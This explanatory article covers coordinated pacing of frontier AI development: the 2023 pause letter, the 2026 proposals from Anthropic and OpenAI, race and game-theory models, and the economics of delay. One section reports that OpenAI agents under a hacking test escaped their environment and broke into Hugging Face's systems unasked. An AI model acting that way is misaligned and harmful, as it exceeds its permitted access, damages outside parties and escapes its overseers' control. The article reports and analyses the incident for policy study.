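# Coordinating the Pace, Accountability and Objectives of AI Development

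## What coordinated pacing means and where the idea came from

Coordinated pacing is the idea that governments and the companies building the most capable AI models should agree on how fast those models advance, who answers for the results and what the work is for. Its supporters want AI development to continue, but more slowly than competition would drive it. The idea has roots in a 2023 campaign for a pause. It became central to AI policy in 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, each proposed a version of it. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

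### Pace, accountability and objectives

Pace is the rate at which AI capabilities advance, and pacing means setting that rate deliberately so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Accountability means that a developer must show what it has done to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Objectives are the goals AI development should serve and the limits people place on what developers build.

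Suppose a developer announces that it will wait three months before training its next model. If nobody outside the company can check, it could train the model under another project name, and a rival has no reason to wait too. If the company never decided what the wait was for, it may keep its word and then train the same model with the same faults. Outside inspectors with a clear list of faults would not help much either if the company started training the next model before they had finished.

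In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the question about older calls to slow down was always "what would you do with the extra time?"

### How pacing differs from a pause and from acceleration

A pause is a halt to some defined activity, such as training or releasing models above a given capability, for a set time or until a condition is met. Acceleration is the policy of advancing capabilities as fast as possible and removing whatever stands in the way. Under pacing the work continues, and agreed conditions govern its speed. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. (To align a model is to make its behaviour follow its developers' intentions.)

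Pacing can resemble a pause, since a developer that paces may stop one activity for some weeks. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and continued small-scale research in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced such measures, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

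In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The demand is fair because only the argument about authoritarian states depends on someone staying outside the agreement, so his answer would distinguish his doubts about cooperation from his confidence in the technology.

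Supporters of acceleration also point to outsiders who would not slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that slowing down lets adversaries without the same scruples catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as the lead their companies hold. Advocates of pacing do not dislike speed itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced his own proposal for limits with the words "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", as quoted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

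### How developers make a frontier model

Proposals for pacing act at different points in a model's life, so the stages matter.

Training comes first and begins with pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The network learns to predict what comes next by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, which store what it has learned. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This is how it learns to follow instructions, write working software and use tools.

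During and after training, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deception or cheating on a task. Outside evaluators sometimes take part.

Employees usually start using a model before the public hears of it, and much of their work with it is building the next model. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, though people still chose most of the goals.

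Release is the last stage. The developer offers the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to run.

A rule that applies only at release misses risks that arise earlier. By the time a model reaches the public, its developer may already have used it for weeks to speed up work on its successor, and an intruder could have stolen its weights. Anthropic had long asked for compulsory risk assessments of commercially released models. Amodei now also wants assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

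### From the 2023 letter to the statements of June 2026

The campaign for a pause became widely known through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the pause did not take place.

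The letter already contained several parts of later pacing proposals, including outside checking, participation by all the leading companies, and a stated use for the pause. The signatories also wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The letter did not include a test based on measurements for when training could resume.

Amodei thinks the letter came too early. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is stronger against a pause for laboratory research than against the rest of the 2023 programme, which included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and liability for harm. Governments could have started on those measures regardless of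 what the models could do. In a 2026 discussion of what a credible slowdown would need, Favaro and Clark observed that earlier arms-control regimes had taken decades to build and added, "We don't have that long."

Other proposals addressed these gaps. On objectives, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, though the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replaced a fixed pause period with a test. In its five-step scheme, developers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed evaluation triggers the coordinated response. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute itself went further, calling for a prohibition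 on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. About 134,000 people signed the statement.

The companies took up the subject together in June 2026. On 4 June (a date inferred from Fortune, 2026), Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's account of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. They call it full when a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that it could come sooner than most institutions expect. They wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone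 could verify. Any credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Press accounts made the position sound stronger than it was. Fortune described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* said the company endorsed a unilateral slowdown, but Favaro and Clark had written that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory led and achieve little else. Critics also doubted the forecast behind the proposal, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

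OpenAI followed on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), backed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also listed an automated AI researcher as a main company goal. They thought it might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and argued that alignment work needs such a system. Anthropic had just named the same technology as the reason a slowdown might become necessary.

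### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' statement

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. One of the models was more capable than anything the company had released. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had concluded Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. He considered the incident serious because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and because a more capable group with the same tendencies could do far greater harm. A rule about public release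 would not have applied, because the incident happened during testing.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to ...". The statement does not mention the Hugging Face incident. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief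 strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi saw this as the reason so many could sign, since a person could support preparing the tools without believing it was time to use them or accepting any particular view of the danger.

The statement left room for different views, as the signatories' personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. The Decoder noted that his colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms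 voluntarily, before the government stepped in. OpenAI itself replied that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement is good evidence that people inside the laboratories were worried about automated research, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on a remedy.

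### September 2026: the chief executives reply to Amodei

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and moved from preparing tools to using them. Two things had convinced him, he wrote: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation of AI, and there had been the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

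- Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such coordination difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

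Berkowitz recorded the order of the replies, which came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the public would know they were seeking rules that favour themselves.

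Most of this was brief approval. Altman made the firmest promise, saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. By early November, however, The Washington Post had noted that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

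### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned his plan into an outline for legislation that would cover only developers at or near the frontier. It contains five principles, which Mynavi News and Diario TI both summarised:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
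- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work.
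- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for standards that developers would share. The first was to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The second was to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each of a series of capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability. They favoured measuring capability by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. They wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which is how well people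 or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. Pachocki's essay of 22 November had led up to the proposal, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) noted. Altman and Brockman also gave a commercial reason for common standards. The September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and the company had no way of knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

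The proposals overlap on pace, since both would make further progress depend on proof of safety. Altman and Brockman say more about objectives. They would limit how far even a perfectly aligned system may exceed people, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Amodei says more about accountability. His plan gives public authorities the power to refuse, while OpenAI's relies on agreement among laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that Altman and Brockman name nobody to verify compliance and no consequence for a company that breaks the agreement. But thezvi doubted that even compulsory risk reports and audits would be effective, because a developer that wanted to game them probably could. Neither proposal gives a figure for the level of capability at which a developer would first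 have to wait.

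## Why developers do not slow down alone

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down alone, which would put them at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. A developer that spends two extra months on safety gives its rivals two months to catch up, and the public gains little if one of those rivals then releases a model developed with less care first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to do better by taking less.

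### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the incentive not to slow down. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly determined capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

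A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a successful AI. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's win. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. No team in the model is indifferent to safety, because a disaster leaves even the team that caused it with 0.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

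1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. If the runner-up does this, it wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The runner-up therefore undercuts only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

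The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), where 1 is total safety. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its safety to win. Halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. If the lead shrinks to zero, the leader's safety also falls to zero, however small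 the enmity.

Governments and companies can do little about Δ, but they can try to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quoted. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A runner-up that keeps such a promise has no reason to undercut the leader. But the promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the other project deserves help.

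### More rivals and more information

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that information about capabilities can increase the danger. They compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's.

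Their formulas show the size of both effects. Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities, like their safety levels, range from 0 to 1. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anything about capability and 67% in either of the other cases. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%, respectively.

Knowledge of capabilities is harmful here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A leader that can see a rival close behind lowers its safety to stay in front. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. As an exception, extra teams make the race safer when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

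This finding concerns information about capability, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the embedded evaluators and public risk reports in Amodei's plan. The model includes no agreements, so it cannot show what happens when a team learns that its rival has kept a safety promise. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy about capability can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. Evaluators could avoid some of the problem by reporting whether a company has met its commitments without revealing how far ahead it is.

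### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether such reports would be enough depends on whether a company would slow down if it were certain that its rival had. It would do so in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead. The table gives illustrative payoffs to one company, with higher numbers being better.

| The company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
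|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows down | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. In the assurance game, the best choice depends on whether a company trusts its rival to slow down. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above one half.

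Two equally capable teams in the race model face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If enmity is 0.5 and both teams choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.75. A team that cuts its safety very slightly is certain to win and raises its expected payoff to almost 1. Its rival has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions and both have an expected payoff of 0.

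The two games require different policies. Inspection can solve an assurance game because it makes each company more confident that the other has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company still gains by racing even when it knows the other has slowed down, so policy has to change the payoffs, for example through fines, liability for harm or a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

Repeated dealings between companies can also help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues noted that this can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. They added that very rapid AI progress would weaken the effect, because a single round might then matter more than all the later ones.

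Public statements by developers mostly describe an assurance game. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down if others at the frontier verifiably did so. Amodei thinks companies should set standards together without waiting for laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that this process "will go better with the verifiability" of permanent embedded evaluators. These statements are weak evidence, however, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would slow down if they did. The situation Amodei describes between countries is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he expects a broad agreement to limit the overall rate of AI development to be much harder because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

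Nobody can be sure whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues pointed out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but only some changes that solve a stag hunt also solve a prisoner's dilemma. That is a reason to back inspection with penalties, at least where a mistake would be very harmful.

### What makes cooperation likelier

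Askell and colleagues identified five factors that increase a company's incentive to cooperate, by which they mean developing AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same:

- **High trust.** The company is more confident that others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** It gains more when everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure.** It loses less if it cooperates and others do not.
- **Low advantage.** It gains less by exploiting others' cooperation.
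- **Shared downside.** It does worse when nobody cooperates.

Each factor corresponds to a number in the payoff calculation, so policymakers can ask which number a measure would change. Embedded evaluators mainly raise trust. Fines reduce the advantage of cheating. A government that buys only from developers with good safety records reduces the exposure of a careful company, which keeps some customers even if its rivals race. The factors also affect each other, because a company has more reason to trust a rival when it sees that the rival would gain less from cheating.

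Close competition discourages companies from slowing down. When two companies are almost level, each has more to gain from pressing ahead if the other slows down, and each knows the other has this incentive. A company that underestimates the danger also sees little reason not to race, and more cautious companies then expect it to race.

Speed is valuable in other industries too, but most of them do not abandon safety to compete. Askell and colleagues gave the pharmaceutical industry as an example. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

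They gave several reasons why these pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. Few laws dealt specifically with AI in 2019, when they were writing, but the limit on what a company can pay still applies.

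"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward high safety standards. None of this requires them to stop competing, since two companies can agree on minimum safety tests while each tries to build the better model.

### A lead as a budget for delay

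Even without an agreement, a developer with a lead can slow down a little before its rivals catch up. The larger the lead, the longer it can delay. For example, a company might be three months ahead of its nearest domestic rival, in a country whose best models are nine months ahead of any foreign model. If the company slows down alone, it can spend three months on extra safety work before that rival catches up. If all the domestic developers slow down together, they have nine months before a foreign developer catches up.

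If the companies use four months of their nine-month lead to delay one model, they have five months left for all the models after it. They can also slow down gradually. At half speed they lose half a month of their lead every month, so the nine months would last a year and a half. Both calculations assume that rivals continue at the same rate.

Amodei's estimates of the real gaps are close to those in the example. He wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, about half of a three-month lead, and he called that delay "very substantial" in such a race.

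The same arithmetic may explain why Anthropic does less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. Freedom Bunker reported that the company's own waiting period is 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Ninety days would use up a three-month lead if work on the next model stopped completely. Anthropic would actually lose less of its lead, because researchers could keep using older models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

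Other estimates of the gap with China are similar, but some of these writers doubt that a lead shrinks by a month for every month of delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese developers about six to seven months behind and suggests adding roughly two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Chinese developers save time by following closely. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt methods others have tested and buy training data after its price has fallen. Without this help they would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

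If American companies delayed each release by six months, their followers would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps followers, so these estimates could be quite wrong.

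In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a leading American company could use some of its lead over China for safety work and regain it later, because it has more computing power. He thinks measuring the lead in months is therefore a mistake. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that one leading American company might have 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks the company's advantage could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Anthropic also calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Parrack's argument depends on the United States keeping this advantage, and he considers what would happen if export controls on chips failed.

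These arguments apply more to a country than to a company. A developer that slows down alone still faces domestic rivals with access to the same kinds of chips, and foreign developers can copy whichever American company moves ahead of it.

### Does the winner take everything?

The race model ends when the first team finishes, but real AI companies release one model after another, and several can make money at the same time. Askell and colleagues pointed out that coming second can even be an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. They cited studies which found that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. They presented their own analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

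A race without a finish line can still push companies to compromise on safety, because closely matched companies want to stay ahead. But a company that falls behind can catch up, so it has less reason to gamble everything on one model.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raised a similar objection to talk of a national lead. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and an American model may rank first in September and a Chinese one in October. He argued that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling a cyberattack that the other side can neither detect nor recover from. On this view, a lead of a few months on a general ranking is a poor guide to how long a country can safely delay.

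Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to think there may be something like a finishing line. If a model can build a better successor, a small lead could grow with each generation, and the company in second place might never catch up. Being first would then be most valuable when developers most need time to check their models. Kumari reported that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Governments and companies that believe this have a reason to race even if it is false.

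### The "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but he argues that it can also improve safety through a "race to the top". Companies can adopt safety techniques that other developers publish. Responsible practices can also attract talented staff and push competitors to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on risk can help society oversee the industry.

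Amodei's main example is recruitment. He wrote that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to give this reason to the employers they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

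If he is right, the payoffs in the table change. A careful company loses less when its rivals race, because it gains staff and customers, and a careless one gains less from racing. A large enough effect would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

There is little evidence that the effect is large. The recruitment story is Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures for how much other companies changed. OpenAI publicly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model by several months. Job candidates and customers can reward only what they can see, and neither group represents everyone an accident might harm.

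Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because others pay more attention to what it does, but that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to protect its lead, and both make it harder to slow down alone. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still wants coordination and legislation, and in September he argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work without losing their commercial advantage.

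## Choosing a pace: slowing, accelerating and conditional progress compared

Even if every frontier developer could trust its rivals to slow down, companies and governments would still have to decide whether slowing down was worthwhile. Delay postpones the good that AI could do, and it makes people safer only if someone uses the time to reduce a danger. Economists and philosophers who have modelled this choice reach conclusions ranging from stopping at once to pressing ahead despite a large risk of extinction, mostly because they value different things and make different assumptions about what happens during the delay.

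### A test for delay

Delaying AI development by a year is worthwhile if the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value a catastrophe would destroy, is greater than the benefits people forgo by waiting.

Suppose that advanced AI is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if it leads to catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, going ahead now has an expected value of 90. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces the value of success by 1%, because the benefits arrive later, but safety work during the year cuts the risk to 8%. Waiting is then worth 0.92 × 99, or about 91.1, which is better than going ahead now. If the companies waste the year and the risk stays at 10%, waiting is worth only 0.90 × 99, or 89.1, because the benefits are delayed with no gain in safety. To break even, the year's work has to bring the risk down to about 9.1%.

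If AI could eventually prevent most deaths, a loss of around 1% for each year of delay would be about right for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to g = 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

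v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI brings growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything. As people grow richer, staying alive becomes more valuable to them relative to further growth, and eventually the gamble stops paying. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

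The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. At 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling. If δ is 1%, a society with γ = 1 should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, already less than 6, and society should never start. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, so the useful result is how much a small change in δ alters the answer.

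In his second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts AI, instead of every year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is an economy that grows by 2% a year and in which 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
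| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When welfare has an upper limit, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Longer life justifies much more risk because it directly offsets the risk of death. For example, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Bostrom starts by comparing life expectancy if superintelligence is launched now with life expectancy if it never is. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. Jones uses the same reasoning to show that someone who values every year of life equally would accept a 50% risk to double their life expectancy. Bostrom's threshold is higher because he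 assumes a 35-fold gain.

These thresholds compare using AI now with never using it, so they are of little help in choosing a pace. If a few years of work could cut the risk from 20% to 5%, going ahead at 20% could be a serious mistake even for someone willing to accept 30%. Jones wrote that it may be best to delay while the risk can still come down. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

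### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculated the best length of a delay. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀, and safety work reduces it by a fixed fraction every year. Meanwhile people die at the ordinary rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year, which would fall to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would save no more expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost:

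t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

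Long waits make sense when the risk is high and safety work is making slow but real progress. A long wait is unnecessary if the work will soon be finished, and it achieves little if the work is making almost no progress.

The delays are short partly because the death rate is simplified. The rate used is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, about three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day. Most people now alive will die in old age, so fewer than one in 40 will die this year even if they have an average of 40 years left. With a death rate of 0.8%, the eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly a decade.

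In Bostrom's analysis, valuing the near future more than the distant future lengthens the best delay if AI only extends life, but a large improvement in the quality of life can shorten it. He expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test the system itself and use it to help them. He suggests that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year before the gains diminish. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. The pause could last until the system repeatedly passes safety tests, with more work after any failure.

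A late pause requires developers to keep the finished system under control while they study it. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, is a reason to doubt that they could. Developers would also need a lead over their rivals or an agreement with them.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own conclusion is more cautious. He considered only the interests of people alive today, and he warned in a preface to the online version that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

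### Slower release and slower research

Society may be able to learn about a technology's dangers before relying on it everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, so a sector should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with it.

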